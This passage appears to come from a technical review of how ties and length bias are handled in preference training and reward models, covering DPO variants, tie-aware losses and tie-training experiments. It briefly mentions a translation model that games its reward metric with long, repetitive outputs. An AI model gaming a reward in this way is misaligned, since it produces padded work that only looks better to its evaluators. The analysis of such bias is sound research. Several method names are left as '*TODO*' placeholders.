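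Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of the summarization data and retrained with ordinary DPO, and the result favours the noise explanation. The new model's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the swap, a difference of six summaries out of 256. The tie models reached 68.0% and 68.8% at the same $\beta$ of 0.3. All these win rates come from PairRM, a reward model that agreed fairly well with GPT-4.

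The effect on peak quality was smaller. In Chinese–English, excluding one run whose outputs grew uncontrollably long, the best BLEURT score was 67.1 for clear pairs alone and for both tie models, and 66.6 with forced ties. In French–English, the best scores were all between 76.4 and 76.6. In summarization, clear pairs alone and Davidson both peaked at 71.5%, forced ties at 69.5% and Rao–Kupper at 68.0%, each with a standard error of about 3 points.

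### Drift and length are different things

Chen and colleagues measured drift from the starting model with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. In Chinese–English with $\beta$ at 0.7, the divergence was 44.1 with clear pairs alone, 13.3 with forced ties, 8.0 with Rao–Kupper and 15.0 with Davidson. For a true tie, the ideal DPO model keeps the starting model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so each tie limits how far the new model drifts.

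This limits what ties can do about length in DPO. If the starting model is ten times as likely to write the long bread reply as the short one, a margin of zero preserves that ratio. The tie makes training less likely to strengthen a preference for length, but it doesn't remove a preference the starting model already had.

The drift figures also depend on the task. In summarization with $\beta$ at 0.1, the tie models drifted further than ordinary DPO on clear pairs (40.5 and 54.1, compared with 26.8). Their losses push harder on wins at most margins, and Davidson's model behaves as if $\beta$ were half as large. Chen and colleagues didn't run either tie model without ties, so their results can't separate the effect of the ties from that of the new loss.

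The translation experiments measured length as a ratio to the length of the reference. In Chinese–English with $\beta$ at 0.1, ordinary DPO on clear pairs produced translations three times as long as the references, and BLEURT scored these long, repetitive outputs well. Forced ties brought the ratio down to 1.16 and Rao–Kupper to 1.22, so explicitly modelling the tie had no advantage on length.

It did worse in French–English. With $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.2, ordinary DPO kept the length ratio between 0.98 and 1.10, with or without ties, while Rao–Kupper's rose from 1.20 to 1.57. One Davidson run reached 4.35. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large divergence from the starting model is a good indicator of runaway length, but the Rao–Kupper run at 1.57 had a divergence of only 11.8. That run also scored below the starting model on COMET, another translation metric, so it fits their description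 of a model that games the reward. These runs used 800 pairs of each kind and a single random seed, so they may be unstable, but they show that a model can become wordier while staying close to its starting point.

### A test with human ties

*TODO* uses the Rao–Kupper formula with a threshold of 0.5, which makes $\nu$ about 1.65. Its experiments compare this method with ordinary DPO, using Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B trained on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of ties. Another experiment uses Mistral-7B trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each Mistral model picked the preferred answer.

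| Training data | Ordinary DPO | *TODO* |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40 | 77.20 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00 | 76.40 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.47 | 76.80 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.33 | 78.47 |

On the human votes, adding ties lowered DPO's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised *TODO*'s by 1.7. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the differences are small. If the Arena test had 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback test did, the final gap of 2.1 points is about 32 pairs.

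Factors other than the tie formula affect the benchmark scores. On Mistral-7B, *TODO*'s largest lead over DPO, averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, was 71.0 to 66.2. That lead came from training without any ties, so the tie formula can't have helped. On strict pairs, the method is DPO with a fixed offset of 0.5, and either that offset or variation between runs produced the lead. Variation between runs is a serious possibility, because DPO's own average rose by more than four points when the data included 10% forced ties, then fell by about five when the share went from 20% to 30%. On Llama 3-8B, *TODO*'s lead was never more than about 0.6 points.

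None of these scores shows whether the models relied less on length. All the UltraFeedback test pairs have a winner, and if winners tend to be longer, a model can gain accuracy by favoring longer answers. A more useful test would be to check how often each model scores the longer answer higher in the Arena ties left out of training.

### What forced ties do to a reward model

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* analyzes the error that arises when raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but cannot report ties. It assumes that they pick either answer with equal probability when they see a tie. A Bradley–Terry model then learns margins that are too small. With $\nu = 3$ and a true margin of 2, the preferred answer wins 71% of comparisons outright and half of the 25% that would have been ties, for a total of 83%. Under Bradley–Terry, that win rate corresponds to a margin of 1.61. The error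 never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$.

This error shrinks the margins but keeps their order, and a margin of zero stays at zero, so the error can't make a reward model prefer the longer of two equal answers. This assumes that raters guess evenly, so it doesn't cover raters who lean toward length.

To correct the compression, the paper adjusts the margin before it enters the DPO loss. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset reached 53.3% accuracy with $\nu = 1$ (ordinary DPO), 55.8% with 2, 60.4% with 5 and 59.6% with 10. These are all whole multiples of 1/240, so the test may have used only 240 pairs, and the results for 5 and 10 would then differ by two pairs. The correction also goes in the wrong direction, because the algorithm enlarges the model's margin and then fits the enlarged margin to the verdicts, which makes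 the model's own margin even smaller. In the example above it would settle at 1.28, further from the true value of 2. Better margin estimates therefore probably don't explain the gain in accuracy.

In the paper's other main experiment, two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b-instruct, each judged which pairs of real answers in HH-RLHF were equally good. Llama found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen found 3,553. The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao–Kupper formula. The language model that hadn't labelled the ties compared the results. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and did best when every pair was a tie.

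That last result has a simpler explanation than the one the paper gives. DPO normally starts with the trained model identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero, and at zero a Rao–Kupper tie has no gradient. Trained only on ties, the Rao–Kupper version would never change. The paper would then be comparing an untrained model with one that DPO trained on forced choices, and the untrained model did better. This is good evidence that forced choices on ties can do harm, but it isn't evidence that a model learns anything from ties alone.

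### Choosing the tie parameter

The three studies made very different assumptions about how often answers with equal scores tie. Under Rao–Kupper, the rate is $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, which is 24% for *TODO*, 50% for Chen and colleagues, and 67% for the main experiments in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, where $\nu$ is 5. In *TODO*, a tie is never the most likely outcome, because even when two answers have equal scores, each has a 38% chance of winning. A tie is the most likely outcome at equal scores only when $\nu$ is above 2.

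Setting $\nu$ too high inflates the margins. Suppose raters compare many similar pairs, and the better answer wins 60% of the time, loses 20% and ties 20%. A $\nu$ of 1.63 and a margin of 0.90 fit these verdicts exactly. If the developer instead fixes $\nu$ at 3, the fitted margin rises to 1.27, and at 5 it rises to 1.68. With a higher $\nu$, an answer needs a larger lead to win, so the same wins imply a larger margin. In DPO, this has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$ and lets the model drift further from the reference model.

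*TODO* reports that results barely change for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8, which correspond to tie rates of 5% to 38%, and Chen and colleagues got good results without tuning. But quality scores may not show the pull of length, so someone who cares about it would need to check how margins on ties vary with length at each setting. The parameter can also be estimated from the verdicts if the dataset has kept the natural share of ties.

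### Ties inferred from a model's own scores

The summarization data had no marked ties, so Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model on the full dataset and used its scores to find some. For each prompt, they labeled the pair with the smallest margin a tie, which made ties about 15% of all pairs. Swapping the winners in these pairs suggested that they were close in quality on average, but it doesn't rule out a subtler problem with length.

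Suppose the scoring model has the weights from the 1,000-pair example without ties, 1.52 for quality and 0.67 for length. It will score a long answer and a short one equally when the short one is better by 0.44 units of quality. Training the next model on that pair as a tie teaches it that a unit of length is worth 0.44 units of quality, which is the first model's bias. The pair would not change the first model's weights, because its margin is already zero. Ties chosen this way can pass a length preference from one model to another, whichever formula the loss uses.

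An outside metric avoids that circularity but may itself favor longer text. BLEURT, for example, could rate a long, repetitive translation as tied with a sound one.

### Score distributions and video models

A more recent approach gives every answer a distribution over scores instead of a single number. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model reads one answer, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become the distribution. An answer's chance of winning is the chance that a score drawn from its distribution is strictly higher than one drawn from the other answer's:

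$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

If the model gives each bread reply an even chance of scoring 7 or 8, each reply has a 25% chance of winning, and the remaining 50% is the chance of a tie. The model therefore gives ties a probability without a tie parameter. But it is trained only on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and the loss rewards only strict wins for the chosen answer, so equal scores count as failures. The two-way version of UltraFeedback is one of the two main sources of training data, and if its hidden ties remain in the data, the loss pushes the tied answers' scores apart.

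An extension of the method also labels answers as good, normal or bad. Two answers can share a label, but the chosen one must still score higher within that band, so "both good" doesn't count as a tie either. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, the new loss improved accuracy over Bradley–Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Using only the most likely digit as the score produced so many ties that accuracy dropped by 8.7 to 17.5 points, so the researchers used the average of the distribution. These results measure how well the model picks winners. To test the effect of length, one could train on the tie probability, $\sum_i p_A(i)\,p_B(i)$, for pairs that people judged equal, and then check whether the average scores still rose with length.

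In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for generated video, using Bradley–Terry with ties as the starting objective. Their data mix close comparisons, such as two clips from the same generator, with 12,000 easy ones between real and generated footage. Despite the tie-aware loss, the model learned from the easy pairs to exploit superficial artifacts that separate real video from synthetic, and it became less sensitive to the fine differences that matter in close pairs.

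Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins. Rao–Kupper does this more strongly than Bradley–Terry. At a margin of 3, the gradient from a win has magnitude 0.13 under Rao–Kupper with $\nu = 3$, compared with 0.05 under Bradley–Terry. To counter this, they stopped easy pairs from contributing to the gradient once their margin exceeded the running average for the close pairs. Their printed objective for this contains only win terms, so the margins are limited by this cap rather than by a tie term. In text, the easy pairs would be ones where a detailed, correct answer beats a short, wrong one. A tie formula alone can't stop a model from learning length from those pairs.

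## Experiments that train on equally good answers of different length or style

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models change the loss and use whatever ties the dataset contains. Another option, tie training, keeps the ordinary loss and uses pairs made to be equally good but different in length or style.

### How to make a tie on purpose

The most direct method is to rewrite an answer. For example, a person or a language model can pad the short bread reply to 150 words without adding a fact. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build pairs with similar content and different lengths, and pairs with similar length and different content. The two sets complement each other, because a strict pair with no length difference trains the quality weight without changing the length weight. Crome (2025), a method for training reward models, also uses two kinds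 of pairs. It labels pairs as ties when they differ mainly in incidental features, and adds strict pairs that differ in an attribute of quality such as factual accuracy.

Swapping incidental fields is more reliable. A program can strip the bullets from the long bread reply and leave every word in place, so nobody has to judge whether the two versions are equally correct. This works less well for length, because a program can delete an opening that restates the question but needs a language model to add a hundred words of natural prose.

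The remaining method pairs two answers that were written for other prompts. If someone asks why bread dough rises, an explanation of the tides and a recipe for lentil soup are equally useless, however much they differ in length. Moya and colleagues suggest using such pairs when nobody can list the incidental features in advance. The drawback is that a reward model rarely has to choose between two irrelevant answers in practice.

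### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used irrelevant answers to train what they call a robust reward model. They started with about 700,000 preference pairs from public datasets, whose curators had already deleted pairs with similar scores. The chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in around 60% of these pairs.

For each prompt, they borrowed the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts. With the prompt's own two answers, that makes six, which can form fourteen new pairs:

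- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The answer that belongs to the prompt wins, even if it was the rejected one in the original data.
- In six pairs, both answers are borrowed, and the pair gets a tie label of 0.5.

Some of the ties reuse a chosen and a rejected answer from a different prompt. If a reward model scores the chosen answer higher because it is longer, it will probably still do so under the wrong prompt, and training on the tie label will penalise the difference in scores.

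Most of these new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. This means they kept a tie only if the ordinary model gave one answer at least a 70% chance of being preferred. They kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs, for a total of 2.4 million with the originals.

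The language model Gemma-2-9b-it then wrote five answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best and worst for training it with DPO. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test that an AI judge scores out of 10.

| Reward model | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 |
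| RRM | 1,723 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 |
| RRM without the ties | 1,722 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.44 |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 |

Answers became 29% shorter, and the raw win rate, not adjusted for length, rose slightly. But removing the ties changed almost nothing, so this experiment gives no evidence that ties shorten answers.

The eight strict pairs can explain the whole effect. Across the full set of new pairs, every answer appears four times as a winner under its own prompt and four times as a borrowed loser, so winners and losers have the same average length. In the small-margin formula, these pairs add to the spread of length differences, $\Sigma_{\ell\ell}$, without adding to the average difference, $\mu_\ell$. A balanced tie does the same, so the ties could add little further effect.

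The filter probably skewed the data toward shorter chosen answers. It kept the pairs that the ordinary reward model got wrong, and if that model scored longer answers higher, it would have made more mistakes on pairs where the relevant answer was the shorter one. This would explain why chosen answers in the final dataset were shorter on average than rejected ones. Some of the drop in length may therefore come from this skew rather than from training on data in which length carries no information.

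Liu and colleagues also tested an artificial feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, then retraining both reward models. They then added the phrase to random candidate answers and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did. As with length, the borrowed pairs balance the phrase between winners and losers, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the ties from that of the strict pairs.

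The paper claims to prove that training on the augmented data removes any effect of incidental features on the reward model's preference. This claim is too strong, because the mixture still contains the original pairs, whose winners are still longer. RRM also takes both answers as input at once, so it could learn to ignore length when neither answer fits the prompt but still use it when both do. The augmentation also lowered accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 94.6% to 90.6%, although it raised the average over all parts from 80.6% to 84.2%.

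ODIN, the baseline in the last row, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains the quality output to be uncorrelated with length. FiMi-RM (2025) fits a possibly nonlinear relation between length and reward, then corrects for it. Such methods don't need equally good pairs, but someone must first specify which feature to correct for. ODIN's answers were the shortest in the table, and their raw win rate was four points below the ordinary model's. The judge may have preferred longer answers, or the correction may have removed some useful detail.

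### Ties in a neural network

Moya and colleagues tested ties more directly by adding them to otherwise unchanged strict data. They first confirmed their formulas on simulated linear models. When half the pairs were ties with large incidental differences, the weights on the incidental features shrank and the weights on the quality features improved. The quality weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had in a model without the incidental features. They improved because a model that stops attributing preferences to length has to estimate the effect of quality properly.

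They then trained a small neural network as a reward model. A simulated rater chose between items according to a hidden quality. A fixed random network mixed noisy signs of that quality with incidental features that tracked it closely in training, and the reward model took the result as input. The two items in each tie pair had the same quality but opposite incidental features, and the winner was drawn at random.

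Without ties, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the researchers reversed the incidental correlations, much worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% on the larger training sets. On small training sets, ties made little visible difference because noise in the sample still limited the network.

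### Choosing hotels

The language-model experiment used a synthetic task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, read two hotel descriptions and had to choose the better hotel. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other fields had no effect on it: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, the better hotel almost always had the more attractive values in all seven.

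Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 strict pairs, then repeated the training with ties making up 30% of the data. Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal value, with the winner chosen at random. In the informative ties, one hotel got the best values in all seven incidental fields and the other got the worst. In the uninformative ties, the incidental fields followed the hotels' true values as usual, so those fields were nearly equal too.

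| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, one in ten informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering it on the original task. The gain was smaller when the correlation disappeared, which is more likely in practice than a complete reversal. In that case, training on informative ties gave accuracy only one point higher than training on uninformative ones.

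A model that ignored the seven fields should do equally well whether they are random or reversed, but the model in the last row did almost four points better when they were reversed. With 2,000 test pairs in each condition, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The model may have ended up slightly preferring hotels with worse incidental fields, which would raise its score on the reversed test but mean it was still using those fields.

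### Whether the extra data explains the gain

The models trained with ties used all 5,000 strict pairs plus about 2,100 ties, so they had 43% more data and took more training steps. The extra training could account for some of the improvement. The simplest way to find out would be a run that replaces the ties with the same number of additional strict pairs, but the hotel experiment doesn't include one.

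Two results from Moya and colleagues count against this objection. Adding strict pairs did not improve the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations, even with 64 times as many. In the hotel task, results were 9.8 points better with informative ties than with an equal number of uninformative ones.

The second result is stronger because it comes from the same model and task, but it accounts for less than half of the gain. The other 12.7 points came with ties that had little incidental contrast, and under the theory such ties should have little effect. Moya and colleagues think these ties' random labels and small differences in value act as a weak regulariser, which discourages large weights in general. Extra training steps are another possible explanation.

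A separate set of runs makes that explanation less likely. Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties and averaged the results over five seeds (repeated runs with different random choices). Adding about 560 ties, or 10% of the data, raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64.1% to 75.5%. A similar number of ordinary pairs would be unlikely to have such an effect, since the model had already seen 5,000 of them. Accuracy reached 86.4% only when ties made up half the data, so the 86.7% in the table, from 30% ties, is probably a little high.

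### Choosing which ties to train on

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth including. Their starting point is the slope of the balanced-label loss. If $d$ is the difference in incidental features between the two answers and $m$ is the margin between them, a tie pushes the incidental weights with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

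This is the slope $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$ from the two-feature model in another form, since $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12 = \tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. When the model scores the two answers equally, both $m$ and the push are zero. The tie may be valid, but the model's scores need no correction. If such a tie enters the data once with a random winner, as in these experiments, it adds only noise.

The best way to rank ties is by influence, which is how much training on a small amount of each would reduce the model's reliance on incidental features. Influence depends on both the size and the direction of a tie's effect after the model has readjusted its other weights, and some ties increase the reliance. In simulated linear models, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. But computing influence exactly requires knowing the incidental features, and even the approximate version needs a gradient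 for every candidate tie.

The margin is much cheaper, because it takes only the probabilities that the model and its starting version give to each answer. If the incidental differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as those in the strict pairs, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to

$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

A tie's expected influence grows with the size of its margin in either direction. A tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5. The rule is therefore to train a model on the strict pairs, score the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest absolute margins. RRM's filter had already done something similar in 2024 by dropping ties that the ordinary reward model scored nearly evenly.

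The main experiments used the same Llama model on two tasks. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie compared a hotel with a copy whose seven incidental fields came from a randomly chosen hotel. The other task used pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, in which the safe one always won. The researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into the responses, usually more of them into the safe one. Each tie compared a safe response with the same response without its diamonds.

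For each method, they picked ties from a pool of 2,000, then trained a new model on 5,000 strict pairs and the chosen ties. These are the results with 500 ties, averaged over three seeds:

| Task and test | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
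| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Both columns use the same number of pairs from the same pool, so extra data can't explain the difference. The accuracies with the correlation removed also rule out a reversed preference as the main explanation, since it would only add errors there. On hotels, margin selection did about as well as the approximate version of influence, and on emojis it did better.

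Moya, Matlia and colleagues also measured the margins directly, on new pairs that differed only in incidental features. In the hotel task, the model trained without ties gave these pairs a mean squared margin of 27.4, or a typical margin of about 5.2. At that margin, the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to one of two equally good hotels being better. The typical margin fell to 2.3 with 500 random ties, 1.2 with 500 selected ties, and 0.7 with all 2,000.

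These experiments also help explain a puzzling result in the translation study by Chen and colleagues, where forcing a winner in each tie shrank the margins without making equal answers look more equal. Here each tie also had a nominal winner, but the method worked. One difference is that coin flips chose the winners here, while the translation study used a metric. Another is that the hotel ties all vary in the same seven fields, so hundreds of random labels can cancel out, whereas near-equal translations differ in many different ways.

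The gains were less consistent in other conditions. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversed hotels was 62.6% with selected ties and 27.2% with random ones, again using 500 ties. But accuracy with selected ties had dropped from 55.7% to 46.0% as the number of ties rose from 300 to 400, so one run is not reliable evidence.

The results also depended on where training started. When the researchers added ties to a model already trained on the strict pairs, instead of training a new one, accuracy improved but the margins on equally good pairs did not shrink. With all 2,000 ties, the mean squared margin on hotels was 32.8, compared with 27.4 for the model trained without ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues conclude that better accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the incidental fields. A second pass over the strict pairs may have enlarged all the margins,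 including those due to quality. Dividing the typical margin on ties by the typical margin on strict pairs would test this.

Selecting ties doesn't necessarily save computation either. It requires one training run on the strict pairs to score the ties and another that includes the selected ties. With 500 selected ties, the two runs process 10,500 pairs in total. Training once on the strict pairs and the whole pool of ties processes 7,000 pairs, and the resulting model reached 95.3% on reversed hotels. Selection makes more sense when each tie is expensive to check, or when several later models can use the same selected ties.

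### Labels that always favour one side

Everything so far depends on balanced labels. If the labels always favor the same feature, a small number of pairs can create a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data gave a reward model a strong preference for a format.

The small-margin formula shows how so few pairs can matter. Suppose that in a share $p$ of pairs the winner has an emoji and the loser has none, and that no other pair contains one. The average difference in emojis is $p$, and so is the average squared difference. Leaving quality aside, the emoji weight is

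$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{p} = \frac{2}{\beta},$$

whatever the value of $p$. The weight depends on how consistently emojis win when they appear, not on how often they appear. Rarer examples only make the model slower to learn it.

Rare features also take fewer ties to correct. If 1% of the strict pairs differ in emojis, and ties that differ in emojis make up 5% of the mixture, then by the formula from the theory section the emoji weight falls by at least 84%. Length differs in almost every strict pair. If it varies as much in the ties as in the strict pairs, the same share of ties is only guaranteed to cut the length weight by 5%. A success with emojis or street numbers is therefore weak evidence of how many ties a developer would need for length.

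One-sided pairs can also cancel an existing bias. Style-Debiased DPO (September 2026) uses them against a known bias. One-sided pairs are far more efficient for this than balanced ties. In the 1,000-pair example, discarding the 200 ties left a length weight of 0.67. Adding 120 equally good pairs in which the shorter answer always wins would bring the weight to zero, while 800 balanced ties would reduce it only to 0.21.

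But one-sided pairs have no natural stopping point, so developers would have to measure the bias, add pairs, and measure again. If the strict data later changed, they would have to adjust the number of pairs too.

### Who decides that two answers are equal

In the hotel and emoji tasks, a program built the tied answers to be equally good. With real answers, a person or an AI has to judge whether two are equally good, and that judge may also favor longer answers.

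Training on that judge's ties with balanced labels would pass on the judge's exchange rate between length and quality, just as training on ties inferred from a model's own scores passes on the model's rate. In the 1,000-pair example, the model trained without ties counts a unit of length as 0.44 units of quality. Ties from a judge with a rate of 0.1 would lower that toward 0.1, and ties from a judge with a rate of 0.6 would raise it.

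The judge who certifies the ties only needs to be less swayed by length than whoever labelled the strict pairs. This could justify paying for careful checks on a few hundred ties after collecting quick judgements on many thousands of strict pairs. The lawyers' scores in the study by Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics might help, but a developer would need to check that the rubric is detailed enough before treating its ties as genuine.

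Checking matters even more when developers select ties by margin. Take the same model, with weights of 1.52 on quality and 0.67 on length, and three pairs that somebody has called equal. In each, one answer is longer by one unit:

| True quality | Margin for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 |
| Longer answer better by 0.5 | 1.43 |
| Shorter answer better by 0.5 | −0.09 |

The pair with the largest margin is a false tie, in which the longer answer is better. A rule that keeps the largest margins would choose that pair first, teaching the model to ignore the difference, and would skip the pair in which the shorter answer is better. The longer answer would therefore be better in every false tie the rule selected, and enough of these pairs could give length a negative weight. This problem couldn't appear in the experiments in *Selective Tie Learning*, because their ties came from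 edits that left quality unchanged or nearly so. A developer with less certain ties could use the margins to decide which pairs a person should check, and train only on those that pass.

Rewriting can introduce errors, since a model may add a claim or blur an explanation when it pads an answer, or drop a qualification when it shortens one. Deleting text that adds nothing is safer. The long bread reply opens by restating the question and closes with a summary, and deleting both would make it much shorter without losing any facts. This is similar to removing the diamonds, although someone would still have to confirm that the deleted text was redundant.

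### From hotels to long answers

The tie-training experiments test features that a program can change without altering the content, such as building ages, lobby sizes and emojis, rather than length. Liu and colleagues measured length, but their ties did not affect it. Kim, Oh and Lee come closest to testing length with their rewritten pairs, and report less length bias in the reward model and more concise answers from the language model. Their data also contain strict pairs of similar length, so attributing these results to the ties alone would require a run without those pairs.

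The synthetic tasks also exaggerate the problem. In the first hotel task, the incidental fields correlated with true value at 0.99, while longer answers won only about 60% of the pairs in RRM's original data. A weaker correlation should do less damage, leaving less for ties to correct. But the length of a real answer can't be assigned separately from its content, which makes the correction harder.

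The hotel and emoji experiments also didn't look at what the trained models write. They checked which of two given responses the model scored higher, relative to its starting version. As in the translation experiments, a model can score two responses equally on this measure and still have the starting model's preference for length. To learn whether training on ties shortens answers, a researcher would have to generate answers from models trained with and without ties and compare their lengths at equal quality.

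A version of the shift between features that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes could also occur with the hotel ties. The informative ties of Moya and colleagues change all seven fields at once, so a balanced label constrains only their combined effect, as it does for length and bullets in the bread pair. A model could strongly reward new buildings, strongly penalize large lobbies, and still score both hotels equally.

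The reversed test couldn't detect this, because it also moves all seven fields together. *Selective Tie Learning* has more variety, since 15% of the hotels that supply the new fields have values drawn independently of each other. But its tests still mostly move the fields together. Changing one field at a time would show whether the model had stopped using them. For text, the same test would separately vary length, bullets, bold type and confident phrasing, including features that the ties weren't meant to correct.

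## Experiments that break ties by length or by a second judgement

Training on ties teaches a model to treat two answers as equally good, whereas breaking ties by a second criterion makes one of them the winner. A developer who pays for every token, or whose users dislike padding, may want the shorter reply about bread to win.

### Preferring the shorter of two close answers

In Meta-Rewarding, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself and trains on the resulting pairs. Its length rule treats answers whose scores fall within a set band below the top score as equally good, and picks the shortest as the winner. For example, if the best answer scores 4.8 at 500 words and the band is 0.3 wide, a 220-word answer that scores 4.6 would win. A wider band produces shorter winners but can lower their quality.

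A later comparison gives little sign that Meta-Rewarding's length rule kept answers short. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with Meta-Rewarding and with Self-Rewarding, an earlier method of the same kind. Meta-Rewarding's answers were about as long as Self-Rewarding's on AlpacaEval 2.0, 16% longer in open writing and 56% longer in summarisation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length rule, because Meta-Rewarding also trains the model to judge better and Self-Rewarding does not.

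Ou and colleagues propose a method that also favours shorter winners. The model compares its own answers in pairs, always naming a winner, and an answer's reward is its win rate. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is between 80% and 120% of the loser's, so a padded answer gains nothing from beating a much shorter one. Within that range, a 90-word answer gets 1.11 for beating a 100-word one, while the 100-word answer would get 0.90 for beating the 90-word one.

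As a side effect, the formula favours answers of typical length for their group, because it divides by the total number of comparisons, including those that don't count. In a group with answers of 100, 105, 110 and 200 words, the 200-word answer can't get any reward, even if it is the best. Neither could a 50-word answer in its place.

Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, propose a rule that needs no band. Each answer loses some reward for every shorter answer that scores as well or better:

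$$r_i = s_i - \frac{c_i}{N}\,d_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, $N$ is the number of answers in the group, $c_i$ is the number of shorter answers that score at least as high, and $d_i$ is the gap between $s_i$ and the next lower score. Suppose the long and short bread replies both score 9.0, and the other two replies in the group score 8.0 and 5.0. One shorter reply scores as high as the long one, so the long reply's score drops to $9.0 - \tfrac14 \times 1.0 = 8.75$, while the short reply's stays at 9.0.

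Since $c_i/N$ is always less than 1, the penalty is smaller than the gap to the next score, and a worse answer can never overtake a better one. However, this also preserves small errors in the scores. If the reward model gives the short reply 8.99, the long reply receives no penalty and stays ahead. If it gives the short reply 9.01, the penalty widens the short reply's lead from 0.01 to 0.26. The rule therefore favors short answers when the scores are noisy, but it can't reverse a reward model's consistent preference for long ones.

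Yang, Lin and Yu tested a version of this formula that compares every pair of answers in a group of eight. They report no experiments with the formula itself. When one answer in a pair is correct and the other is wrong, the correct one gains 5 points and the wrong one loses 5. When both are correct, the shorter gains 1 and the longer loses 1. When both are wrong, the comparison changes neither reward.

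On five maths benchmarks, this cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 4,137 tokens with ordinary training to 2,879. Average accuracy was 49.8% instead of 49.4%, although it fell by two points on one benchmark and rose by 2.5 on another. Each model was trained only once, so the accuracy differences may be chance, but the 30% cut in length probably isn't.

### When a whole group ties

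Tied groups are common in this kind of training. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular maths datasets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one dataset and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. The remaining groups were tied, so the model learned nothing from them.

A small length penalty changes this completely. Take four correct answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and subtract $\lambda$ per token from a reward of 1. The average length $\bar L$ is 500 and the standard deviation is 223.6, so the advantages are

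$$\hat A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda L_i) - (1-\lambda \bar L)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(L)} = \frac{\bar L - L_i}{\text{std}(L)},$$

or +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The penalty $\lambda$ has cancelled out. A developer who makes it ten times smaller, hoping for a gentle push toward brevity, gets exactly the same advantages. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only for penalties near a hundred-millionth per token. Those that use the sample standard deviation get ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

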